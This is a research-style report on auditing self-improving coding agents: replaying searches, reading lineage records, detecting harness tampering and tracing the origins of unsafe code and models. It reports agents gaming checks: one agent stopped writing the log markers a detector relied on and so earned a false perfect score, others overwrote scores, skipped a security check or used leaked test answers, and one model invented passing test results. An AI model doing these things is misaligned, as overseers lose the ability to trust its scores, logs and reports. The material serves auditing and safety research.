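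The design that needs the least compute has the explorer make only one new edit at a time. The auditor gives it the same ancestor 50 times and runs the probe on the 50 children. Since a full run made 80 agents, 1,000 edits take about as much compute as 12.5 runs. The results show how often a single edit produces the capability, which is enough to judge the step from B to D. They can't reveal an edit that makes the capability reachable only through several more edits. In Ferguson and Ofria's experiment, learning appeared between 8 and 91 steps after the largest jump, and at step 279 a count of nearby successes would have pointed in the wrong direction.

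Stopping a replay as soon as a version passes the probe saves time without this problem. But the probe's results must not reach the explorer, which might otherwise start selecting for the dangerous capability. Each successful replay also recreates that capability, so the replays need strict containment.

Many audits would need fewer starting points. E has only three ancestors, and the lines of descent Pelleriti and colleagues collected were also typically short. Running 50 replays from each of three ancestors would take at most 300 run-weeks and $3.3 million. That is still far too much for a routine audit, though perhaps not for an investigation after a serious incident.

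Running fewer replays saves money but reveals only large effects. With ten replays, an estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. Rare capabilities are even harder to assess, because an auditor who sees no successes in 50 replays can't rule out a potentiation as high as about 6%. Fifty replays can therefore show a jump from 2% to 40% but not one from 0.1% to 2%, though both are twentyfold increases.

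### When the original search can't be restarted

Ferguson and Lalejini first ran 1,000 populations of simple programs with little logging. They then recreated the three successful runs exactly by reusing the same random seeds, and saved everything the second time. An auditor usually can't recreate a run this way when the coding agent runs on another company's language model, so the developers must save the archive's state during the original run to make later replays possible.

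If the company has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't run a true replay. A substitute may respond quite differently to the same code, as Zhang and colleagues found when they swapped models. A much stronger model might break into the server from any starting version, and a much weaker one might never break in. In both cases A and B would give the same result, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that B's edit had no effect. It is worse if the company has quietly updated the model under the same name, because the auditor may not know it has changed. Developers can avoid both problems by using a model whose weights they can store.

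The environment can matter just as much, and people may not know which parts of it to record. Lenski's medium contained citrate because the standard recipe included it to help the bacteria take up iron. If the laboratory had recorded only the glucose and left citrate out of the replays, no ancestor could have evolved the ability to use it, and the history would have seemed not to matter. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be an old software package, an open network port or a web page that has since changed. An auditor can check for such gaps by restarting the search from just before D. If the capability never returns, the auditor should suspect that the replay lacks something the original had.

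Even a perfect replay experiment gives only probabilities. If the capability evolves in 48% of replays from B and 6% from A, the original search could still have reached it by a route that doesn't depend on B. The auditor can also run a reversion test on E, which would strengthen the case for B's role if it showed that E uses B's session tool.

It is also unclear how far results from one search apply to others, and whether potentiation usually rises gradually or in bursts. Ferguson and Lalejini list both as open questions. As far as they know, every replay experiment on successive ancestors has used organisms or programs with a single parent. Edits that draw on several programs are common in coding-agent searches, but an auditor who wants to replay them has no worked example to follow.

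## What have audits of self-improving agents found?

Reading a lineage record takes far fewer resources than replaying a search, and several groups have now read the records of self-improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers published the edits that led to their best agents, along with one case of cheating. Other researchers then searched the released records of this and similar systems for edits that make scores or logs unreliable.

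### The path to the best agent

In the main run on SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues made 80 new agents, but only six edits separate the starting agent from the best one:

1. Reject a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and try again, up to three attempts in all.
2. View a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. Replace one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
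4. Summarize the older messages when a conversation gets too long for the model.
5. Produce up to three candidate solutions, run the existing tests on each and pick the best.
6. Show the model its earlier attempts, with their test results, before it tries again.

One person could read this history in a day, but they would have to read the code, not just the descriptions. According to a comment in the code, the new summarizing function leaves the results of tool calls unchanged, but it actually replaces everything except the last two messages with a summary. This looks like an ordinary programming mistake, but an auditor who trusted the comment would be wrong about what later agents could see.

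Two agents in the line scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. These drops could partly be noise, since a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. An auditor should retest both agents and their parents before treating the drops as real.

The edit that introduced exact text replacement produced node 24, the most influential agent in the run. Zhang and colleagues call it a key innovation because so many later agents built on it. This makes node 24 a priority for auditors to test, because anything dangerous in it could have spread widely. But having many descendants doesn't prove that the edit itself mattered. Node 24 solved 40.5% of its tasks, and the explorer's selection formula makes a new agent with that score about four times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 23.3%.

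Node 6, which scored 23.3%, also tried to make file editing more precise. It kept the old editing command and added options for changing single lines or words, while node 24 replaced the command altogether. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much the implementation of an idea can matter. According to the stored changes, however, node 6 modified the original editor, while node 24 modified one that could already display part of a file. Their scores also come from different sets of tasks, because no whole number of successes out of 60 gives node 24's 40.5%. It would be fairer to compare each agent with its own parent.

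The paper also seems to have swapped the two agents' feature requests. The request printed for node 6 is for exact text replacement, which is what node 24 does, and the one printed for node 24 is for edits to lines or words. The swap is easy to spot from the code, but an auditor who had only the requests would have attributed each feature to the wrong agent.

The separate search on the Polyglot benchmark also ended with an agent that makes several attempts and uses the test results from one to guide the next. Two searches from very similar starting agents independently produced the same strategy. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got similar scores (mean 40.7%, standard deviation 2.3 points), but this doesn't show that the runs produced the same tools.

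None of the six edits looks dangerous by itself. As in the six-version example, repeated attempts with feedback would presumably help an attacker as well as a programmer. Zhang and colleagues tested these agents on coding tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the later versions are better at breaking into a server.

### A real improvement and a false one

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the explorer to fix a fault in its own agents. When a conversation got very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. According to Sakana AI, these invented results stayed in the log, and the agent later treated them as proof that its code worked.

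The researchers built a detector for invented tool use. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so if the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three coding tasks, and its final score was the average across them. It could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented tool use, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents because they had seen more cheating when the agents could read it.

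After 150 iterations, two agents stood out:

- Node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls. Later edits tried various remedies, such as deleting claims of tool use from the output when no tool had run. The researchers judged this a real, though partial, improvement.
- Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The stored change showed that it had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing to find, and the original fault remained.

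A score of 1.67 could mean full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third, so the false improvement may have outscored the real one on only one task. A developer who chose by score alone would have picked node 114.

Sakana AI credits the traceable lineage with catching this quickly. The stored code change mattered most, because a reviewer had to read only node 114, its parent and the difference between them. The reviewer also had to know what the markers were for, which was easy here because the people reading the change had designed the detector. An outside auditor would need documentation of every such safeguard to recognize an edit that disabled it.

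### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for edits of this kind on a larger scale. They define "harness tampering" as any edit to the harness that breaks a condition the results depend on, such as one that overwrites an agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. An honest mistake can count, because the definition doesn't depend on what the model intended or whether the agent benefited.

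Wang and colleagues classify each case in two ways. The first is the job that the affected code does: running an agent, evaluating it, selecting it, recording results or passing material on to later iterations. The second is the condition that the edit breaks. There are seven of these:

- Measurements must support the conclusions drawn from them.
- Records must match what happened.
- Computations and decisions must follow the set procedure.
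- Actions must stay within their permissions.
- Protected files must stay intact.
- Results must carry the right source.
- Nothing required may be missing.

The overwritten accuracy is a recording failure in which the record doesn't match what happened. Node 114's edit would probably count as the same kind of failure.

Real edits come without verified labels, so the researchers built a test set. They took recorded changes from three systems and had a language model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. One edit in each pair was tampering, and the other was harmless but in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Sol's prompt included examples of real tampering that people had found in the systems' records. This produced about 1,800 test cases for each of two tasks: judging a given piece of code, and finding the tampering in a whole change. People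 checked the quality of a subset.

The best model on the first task, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4% of the time. Finding the tampering in a whole change was harder:

| Auditor | Tampering found | Harmless controls flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
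| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and fairly accurate. It was much worse at identifying the type of tampering. It correctly identified the affected job in 40.2% of the inserted cases and the broken condition in 46.0%, counting missed cases as errors.

They then ran Luna on every iteration of the main published runs from five systems. ADAS uses a fixed model to design new agents, and AFlow searches for better workflows. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness. The other two are the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, introduced in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The successor's agents can also rewrite the part of themselves that proposes edits.

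| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent | Job often affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown | running agents (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | running agents (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | evaluation (38%) |

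Counting the findings that a final agent carries requires parent links. For each run, Wang and colleagues identified the best agent, traced its ancestors and counted the findings from that line that were still active. They couldn't do this for ADAS, the system with the highest rate of findings, because its release lacks the data needed to connect parents and children. Nobody can tell from the release which of the ADAS findings reached the final agent.

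In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some edits entered the winning line within the first ten iterations and were still there at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. They had fewer later edits to survive than those run lengths suggest, because each iteration adds one agent somewhere in the archive, which may not be on the winning line. In the main Darwin Gödel Machine run, the best agent was only six edits from the start, so an edit that joined its line at iteration 4 may have had to survive only four or five later ones. Auditors should still start with the earliest edits, because those have had the most chances to spread.

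The high share of evaluation findings in Hyperagents also needs careful interpretation, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluation procedure in their experiments as fixed. Some of the flagged edits may have changed checks inside the agent that never affected its official score. Such edits would still count as tampering under the definition, but they would not explain why an agent survived.

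### How many of the findings are real?

Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless controls, and a single iteration can contain many harmless edits. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten harmless edits is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

Ten is a plausible number, though probably on the high side. The six changes behind the best SWE-bench agent contain between three and ten separate blocks of altered code each, and about seven on average. The share of iterations with real tampering can be estimated from these figures. Let p be that share, r Luna's chance of finding a real case (74.9%) and f the chance of a false alarm in an iteration. If each affected iteration has one real case, the share that Luna flags is

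p × [1 − (1 − r)(1 − f)] + (1 − p) × f

Setting this equal to the reported rates and solving for p gives the following:

| Harmless edits per iteration | False alarm in an untampered iteration | Estimated real rate, Darwin Gödel Machine | Estimated real rate, Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 7 | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% | 66% |

With few harmless edits, the estimated real rate is higher than the reported one, because Luna also misses a quarter of the real cases. With ten harmless edits, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate falls from 63.1% to 39%. Under these assumptions, false alarms alone can't explain either system's results, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

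The findings in the final agents' lineages are less reliable, because many could be false positives. The six changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent altered about 40 blocks of code. If all of them were harmless and Luna flagged 6.3%, it would still report two or three findings, not far below the average of 3.5 for the system's final agents.

The real false-alarm rate is probably lower. Wang and colleagues built the controls to resemble tampering, which most edits in a real run, such as a new option for viewing files, don't. AFlow's results also suggest a lower rate. If its iterations contained ten harmless edits each and Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of them, at least 48% of the iterations would have had a finding, but only 18.3% did. AFlow's changes may be much smaller, or Luna may make fewer mistakes on ordinary code. Luna also judges a whole change in one call, so its errors may cluster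 in the same iterations, which would leave more iterations free of false alarms.

But the 6.3% includes only false alarms on the inserted controls. When Luna flagged another part of a change, the test had no verified label to check the flag against. Every finding in the real audit is in code that likewise has no verified label.

Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, as described in their supplement. Such checks are the best way to settle the matter, and they needn't be large. Luna reported 166 findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine. By judging a random sample of 100 findings from all five systems, experts could estimate the share that is real to within about 10 percentage points.

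Even if it were perfectly accurate, this audit would check the integrity of results, not dangerous capabilities. An edit can falsify a log or make an agent better at attacking a server, and it can do either without the other. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, while Luna flagged most of its iterations, partly because they were looking for different things.

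Comparing parent agents with their children can miss some integrity failures. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the code of both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine left the answers to Polyglot-style tasks accessible to the agents being tested. In their early trials, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the answers and used them. They suspect that the older models in the original experiments may not have done so. The fault was in the test environment rather than the agents' edits, and Roesner and Kohno noticed it in logs of the agents at work.

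### Has anyone traced a dangerous capability?

A search of research preprints from June 2025 onwards found no case in which somebody traced a dangerous capability through an explorer's archive. The search did not cover news reports or companies' own incident reports, so such a case may exist. Finding none in the preprints is also only weak evidence that these agents have no dangerous capabilities. The published audits described above examined coding scores and the integrity of results, and none tested successive ancestors for a dangerous skill.

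The closest thing to a traced case is an unsafe habit that Roesner and Kohno planted deliberately. They gave self-improving agents programming tasks that the agents could pass only by skipping a standard security check, and for comparison ran matching tasks that could be passed without skipping it. They then gave the resulting agents ordinary tasks where skipping the check was unnecessary and unsafe.

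Hyperagents and SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always builds on its best version so far, both developed the habit of skipping the check. The habit appeared by the first and second generations in two SICA runs with one model, and by the third and second in two Hyperagents runs. In each case, the system had added an instruction to skip the check. The final agents skipped it in all 30 of their solutions to the ordinary tasks, while agents from the comparison runs never did. Roesner and Kohno got the same result with the Darwin Gödel Machine only after changing its internal instructions, which normally discourage edits that suit just one set of tasks.

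This experiment answers several of the auditor's questions unusually well. The records show when the habit appeared and which edit introduced it, and the comparison runs show that the altered tasks caused it. In one SICA run, a person reading the proposals could also have noticed the problem, because the part of the system that proposes edits described the instruction as bad security practice and suggested restricting it. The system's AI reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction survived.

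Roesner and Kohno also tested whether the habit would disappear by itself by letting one affected agent from each system continue to evolve on ordinary tasks. It remained in all three. A general set of security tasks didn't remove it either. Tasks designed specifically to penalize it removed the instruction completely in Hyperagents, but only weakened the habit or made it conditional in the other two systems. So developers have a fair chance of removing the habit if they know exactly what they are looking for, but may well fail otherwise.

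However, the researchers knew what to test for because they had planted the habit, whereas an auditor investigating an accident would not know. The models could also write the unsafe code from the start, so the edits changed the agents' default behavior rather than their capabilities.

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that the failure was inherited. Roesner and Kohno's experiment illustrates this, because separate runs that shared no altered ancestor acquired the same habit from having the same tasks. Two branches of one archive could easily do the same, and an auditor who assumed inheritance would then look for the habit's origin in a common ancestor that never had it.

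Finding suspicious code in an agent isn't enough either. In one of the modified Darwin Gödel Machine runs, an agent wrote itself a tool that produced unsafe code by default, but it never called the tool, and all its solutions to the ordinary tasks were safe. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) argues that developers often infer a new capability from three signs: the agent has accumulated new material such as tools, its behaviour changes when it loads them, and its score rises. It describes three systems that show all these signs but haven't formed a capability. An auditor who finds an attack tool in D's code should therefore still run the probe on D.

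*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of what happens once a capability has formed. It describes a ratchet, in which dangerous capabilities that enter a lineage stay there indefinitely because selection never favours a less capable agent. The planted habit survived on ordinary tasks, which gives this some support. But "indefinitely" seems too strong, because an explorer can easily lose a capability that it doesn't score, just as Avida programs often lost another function when they gained EQU.

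An auditor looking for a real case could reasonably begin with the best SWE-bench agent, because only seven versions would need testing, including the starting agent. But Roesner and Kohno describe the Claude model behind those versions as deprecated, so the auditor may have to run them on a different model.

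## Can an origin be found when the links are missing?

An auditor can retest the ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent because the system logged every agent's parent. Parent links are less useful when agents also copy code from one another and nobody logs the copying. Suppose one agent writes an unsafe function, a second copies and revises it, and a third copies the revised version. An auditor who finds the function in the third agent can trace it to the version of that agent where it first appeared, but the agent's archive won't show that the function was copied from another agent.

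### Tracing a copied function

*Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by Hanyi Yu and Jiaming Cui, describes a way to find the origin from the agents' saved code alone. The auditor needs every agent's old versions with their creation times, a probe for the unsafe behaviour, and the name of the function responsible. The answer is either the agent and version that introduced the behaviour or a finding that it arose in the audited agent itself. The method has five steps:

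1. *Find the target's first unsafe version.* Later versions may have changed in unrelated ways, which makes them harder to match.
2. *Make a shortlist.* In every other agent, find the version whose function looks most like the target's, and keep the three agents with the closest matches. From each of them, take the first unsafe version and the most similar version.
3. *Swap the code.* Replace the target's function with each candidate's in turn.
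4. *Compare behaviour.* Run the altered program on a fixed set of inputs, and reject the candidate unless every response is the same as before.
5. *Choose the earliest match and repeat.* Go to the first unsafe version of the agent it came from and search again from there, until no earlier match turns up. If even the first search finds no match, conclude that the behaviour arose in the target.

In the experiments, the agents' programs chose a tool for each request and decided whether to ask for confirmation. The unsafe behaviour was skipping confirmation for one kind of request. The fixed inputs were 16 ordinary requests, such as sending an email or reading a calendar, plus seven malformed ones and the probe. The ordinary requests matter because two agents might both skip the confirmation but handle calendar requests differently, which would suggest that they acquired the fault separately.

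### From A through B to C

In the following example, A, B and C are whole agents, each with its own archive, and the numbers are their versions.

| Version | What happened | Skips the confirmation | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | A writes the unsafe function | yes | old handling |
| B2 | B copies the function from A2 | yes | old handling |
| B3 | B revises the function | yes | new handling |
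| C2 | C copies the function from B3 | yes | new handling |
| C3 | C revises it again, and the auditor finds the fault | yes | newer handling |

The auditor traces C3 back to C2, the first unsafe version of C. The candidates are A2, B2 and B3. With the function from A2 or B2, the program handles ordinary requests in the old way, so both fail the comparison. With the function from B3, it behaves exactly as before, so C probably copied from B.

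The auditor then searches again from B2, the first unsafe version of B. B2 and A2 both handle ordinary requests in the old way, so this time A2 matches. The auditor finds no earlier match and correctly names A2 as the origin.

If the auditor had tested only B's first unsafe version, no candidate would have matched C2, and the auditor would have concluded that the fault arose in C. If the auditor had tested both versions of B but not searched again from B2, they would have blamed B. In the experiments, the method was right 75.3% of the time when it tested only each agent's first unsafe version and searched once. Testing the second version as well raised this to 75.9%, and repeating the search without testing the second version didn't raise it. Doing both raised it to 96.8%.

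### How well did it work?

Yu and Cui created 85 scenarios with three to seven agents each, and asked 158 times where a fault in a target agent came from. The fault came from another agent in 135 of these queries and arose in the target in the other 23. They made many of the scenarios harder by having a model rewrite the copied code, or by planting the same fault earlier in an unrelated agent. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the exact agent and version, or reported no outside source when the fault arose in the target.

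| Method | Copied directly (54) | Copied through other agents (81) | No outside source (23) | All queries (158) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Exhaustive matching | 94% | 59% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Earliest unsafe agent, found by bisection | 41% | 48% | 26% | 42.4% |
| Text similarity | 59% | 1% | 0% | 20.9% |

Exhaustive matching tests every version of every other agent but searches only once, so it often stops at an agent in the middle of the chain. All of the full method's advantage over it comes from such chains.

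Bisection did poorly because the first agent to become unsafe was often unrelated to the target. Checking every version in order also scored 42.4%, even though it doesn't share bisection's assumption that a behaviour never disappears. Text similarity tends to pick the most recent copy, and it scored only 5.1% when the audit started from the target's last unsafe version. Starting there did not change the full method's answers.

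Comparing ordinary behaviour was also essential. A simpler version of the method, which accepted any candidate that reproduced the fault, wrongly attributed the fault to another agent in all 23 cases where it had arisen in the target.

### Where the method fails

When Yu and Cui removed the true source's archive, the method named another agent as the origin in 128 of 135 queries, because it can choose only among the archives it has. With complete archives, it had found the exact origin in 130 of the 135. If the source's archive were missing in one audit out of five, more than a fifth of the origins the method named would be wrong, and they would look just like the correct ones.

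The shortlist could be another serious problem in larger systems. The scenarios had five agents on average, so a shortlist of three covered most of the possible sources. Cutting the shortlist to two lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 58.9%. Someone tracing code among hundreds of agents would presumably need a much longer shortlist or a better way to choose it.

The results may not apply to other kinds of fault, because Yu and Cui planted the faults themselves and nearly all were of the same kind. They also refined the method on the 158 queries used for the main result. However, they then tested it, unchanged, on 34 new queries with the same kind of fault. It got all of them right, while exhaustive matching got 22, so the method had not simply adapted to the original set.

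Only 11 queries involved other faults. In some, a program asked for approval when a risk score was above 0.8 but not when it was exactly 0.8. In others, it used the ID of whoever made the request instead of the owner's ID. The method got nine of the 11 right. It got the other two wrong because an agent in the middle of the chain had revised its code in a harmless way and then behaved exactly like an unrelated agent that had the same fault earlier. No comparison on those inputs could have separated the two histories. This may be a common problem among coding agents that use the same language model and work on the same tasks. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, for example, separate runs learned to skip the same security check.

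Dangerous capabilities would be harder to trace than these faults. The test programs gave the same response every time, but an agent that calls a language model may respond differently to the same input. Requiring identical responses could therefore rule out a perfect copy, so the auditor would have to compare how often each response occurs over many runs. The method also assumes that one function is responsible and that one event introduced it. In the six-version example, E's ability to break into a server depends on both the session tool and the retries, which might have come from different agents. The auditor could trace each function separately, but would first need to know that both mattered.

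### Older methods from software engineering

SZZ is a well-known method for finding which change to a program caused a bug. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, by Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, introduced it in 2005. The method starts from the change that fixed the bug, takes the lines that the fix removed, and looks up the earlier change that added them, which is then the suspected cause.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), which tests the method on the Linux kernel, describes two cases it can't handle. SZZ has no removed lines to look up if the fix only adds lines, such as a missing safety check, and no added lines to find if someone caused the bug by deleting code. Both cases could apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114, which fooled its detector by no longer writing markers to the log. If its edit deleted the code that wrote the markers, the fix would be to put that code back,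 and SZZ would find nothing.

SZZ can also blame a change that only reformatted the code. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes variants that ignore formatting and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). With coding agents, SZZ would also tend to blame edits that only restored deleted lines.

For an auditor, the main difference from Yu and Cui's method is that SZZ needs a fix to start from, which somebody who has just discovered a dangerous capability usually doesn't have. SZZ also searches the history of only one project, so it would stop at the edit in which C copied the function from B.

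SZZ's accuracy is hard to measure. According to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), researchers usually decide for themselves which change caused a bug, although they don't always know the software well enough. That study instead used fixes in which the developers had named the change responsible. Yu and Cui planted the faults themselves, so they knew the cause of each one for certain, but this made the test less realistic.

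Delta debugging addresses a different problem, where the auditor knows that some change between two versions caused a failure but not which one. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) used it to find one harmful change among 178,000 changed lines of a debugger within a few hours. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller) extended the algorithm to program inputs and executed statements.

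Suppose the edit from B to D in the six-version example contained eight separate changes. The auditor applies four of them to B and runs the probe, then does the same with the other four. If one group produces the capability, the auditor splits that group in half and repeats the process. If neither does, the capability needs changes from both groups, so the auditor searches each group while keeping all the changes in the other applied. When one change is responsible, this takes at most six tests, though each test of an AI agent may need many trials. Some groups may also leave the agent unable to run.

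Delta debugging would be a good way to find the decisive change in a large edit once the auditor knows that the edit introduced the capability. But it needs the versions from before and after the edit, and it can't show whether the model invented the change or copied it.

### Recovering the parentage of trained models

The same difficulty arises with the language models inside the agents. People often make new models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. If the original model has a dangerous capability, an auditor needs to know which models came from it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, have a documented parent.

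The auditor's options depend on access to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that the weights of parent and child are usually closer together than those of more distant relatives. Distance alone can't show which of two models came first, but extreme weights generally become rarer during fine-tuning, so the model with more of them is probably the parent. Their method, MoTHer, finds the tree that best fits all the distances and the likely direction of each link. It recovered between 83% and 100% of the links in four collections of models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves.

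It did much worse on three families of real models from Hugging Face, where the 2025 study measured its accuracy at 19%, 33% and 51%. That study's own method scored between 79% and 85% with the help of rules about how people use the site. For example, parents nearly always have earlier upload dates than their children, and compressed copies almost never have children. Without the rule about compressed copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. So reconstruction worked best when it could use at least some records and knowledge of how people make models.

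Weights can also reveal some models with several parents. People sometimes merge models by taking a weighted average of their weights, so the merged weights y are approximately

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

and each x is one parent's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, estimate the shares α from a small sample of the weights. For one published merge, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. Their tool also found the right parent for all 13 test models that had one among its eight candidates. It declines to answer when the evidence is weak, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative. A safety auditor may want to set the threshold lower, since a missed relative could leave a dangerous model in use.

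No analysis of weights can detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs without copying its weights. A capability could therefore pass between two models whose weights look unrelated.

### When the weights are secret

Many companies let outsiders use their models but don't release the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore compare outputs. They give two models f and g the same T random prompts x₁ to x_T and calculate how often both continue with the same token:

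μ = (number of prompts for which f(x) = g(x)) / T

A high μ isn't enough, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The test therefore also measures how often g agrees with a set of control models, and identifies f as the parent only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents.

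The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. On the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the parents the test named were correct when the researchers used only four random controls. Two medical models may give similar answers because both specialize in medicine, so the controls should include other medical models. Using more prompts doesn't solve this, because it helped the test find more true parents but also made it pick up more similarities between unrelated models.

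Since μ is the same in both directions, it can't show which model came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get the direction from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to the training examples, and its children partly inherit the increase. For each task, the researchers calculate δ, the average rise in log-probability from a possible parent f to a model m. The score for f being the parent is

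s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

where δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest values and δ_min is the smallest. Suppose that somebody fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. From the mathematics model to the translation model, δ might be 0.5 for translation and 0 for mathematics, giving a score of 0.5. From the base model to the translation model, both tasks improve, say by 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is only 0.1. From the translation model back to the mathematics model, δ for translation is −0.5, and so is the score. The method therefore picks the correct parent and direction.

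On trees of seven or nine models, this score identified 74% of parents when the researchers had the training examples, and 56% when they had only similar examples. Guessing that every model came directly from the base model would have been right 32% of the time. Even at 74%, all three links in a line of descent would be correct only about 41% of the time if errors were independent. The method also assumes that the auditor knows all the fine-tuning tasks and that no model in the tree is missing.

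That last assumption often fails. In the 2025 Hugging Face study, 1,612 of the 33,870 models listed as sources for other models had disappeared from the site. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses uncertainty about ancestry with a method that returns a set of possible ancestors instead of one. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of tests and had 2.1 members on average. This suits an audit well, because testing two or three models for a dangerous capability is much easier than testing 50. But the method's guarantee covers only ancestors that are among the candidates.

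Someone trying to hide a model's origin could also change its outputs on purpose. Nikolić and colleagues do not address this case, and *Stemma* (2026), another test based on outputs, assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade it. An auditor with access to the weights has better options. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that matches the internal activity of two models and is designed to withstand deliberate disguise.

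### Combining reconstruction with a record

Reconstruction works best when a partial record limits the candidates. If OpenEvolve's log shows which five other programs were in the prompt for D, an auditor who suspects copying can start by swapping in code from those five instead of searching every archive. Reconstruction can also check the record. For example, a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model could test whether the model it receives came from that one. Reconstruction may also find relatives that no record would include, such as copies that people took from an archive and developed elsewhere.

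But reconstruction can't replace a record, mainly because it doesn't show what is missing. If C's log records that a function came from B3, and B's archive has since disappeared, the auditor knows that there is a gap and whose archive to ask for. Without the log, the auditor would see only the remaining agents and could easily mistake the closest match for the source. A log needs to store only the source agent and its version for each copied function, which takes far less space than the old code that reconstruction requires.

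## What if the capability came from training data?

Some of an agent's abilities came with its language model, so their source isn't in the archive. In the six-version example, B's session tool and D's retries let the agent keep guessing passwords, but neither edit contains a list of common passwords. The model learned those from its training data. The lineage record covers changes to the code, with the model as a fixed component, so it can't show where that knowledge came from.

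Knowledge from training can also enter the code, because the model writes the edits. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench, the benchmark in their main experiment, was probably in the training data of current models. An edit that looks like a discovery may therefore partly reproduce something the model saw in training.

### Does the gain belong to the model or the harness?

Zhang and colleagues tested the original harness and the best evolved one with other models, and the results show how hard it is to separate the two. The table repeats those scores, each from 200 SWE-bench tasks, and for comparison adds those of the model used in the search.

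| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

With the original harness, the three models are about equally good, given that each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. With the evolved harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats o3-mini by 26.5 points.

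Going from o3-mini in the original harness to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the evolved one raises the score by 36.5 points. Most of that gain comes from combining the new model with the evolved harness, so the share credited to each depends on which changes first. If the harness changes first, it adds 10 points and the model then adds 26.5. If the model changes first, the score falls by 4 points and the harness then adds 40.5. Averaging the two orders gives the harness about 25 points and the model 11, but this is only a convention.

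The model stays the same within a single search, so an edit can still explain why D passes the probe when B fails. But the edit was enough only because the model already had the rest of the skill. If the developers delete D and its descendants, the model will still have that part of the skill, and someone else's harness could bring it out again. To find out where that part came from, an auditor has to look at how the model was trained.

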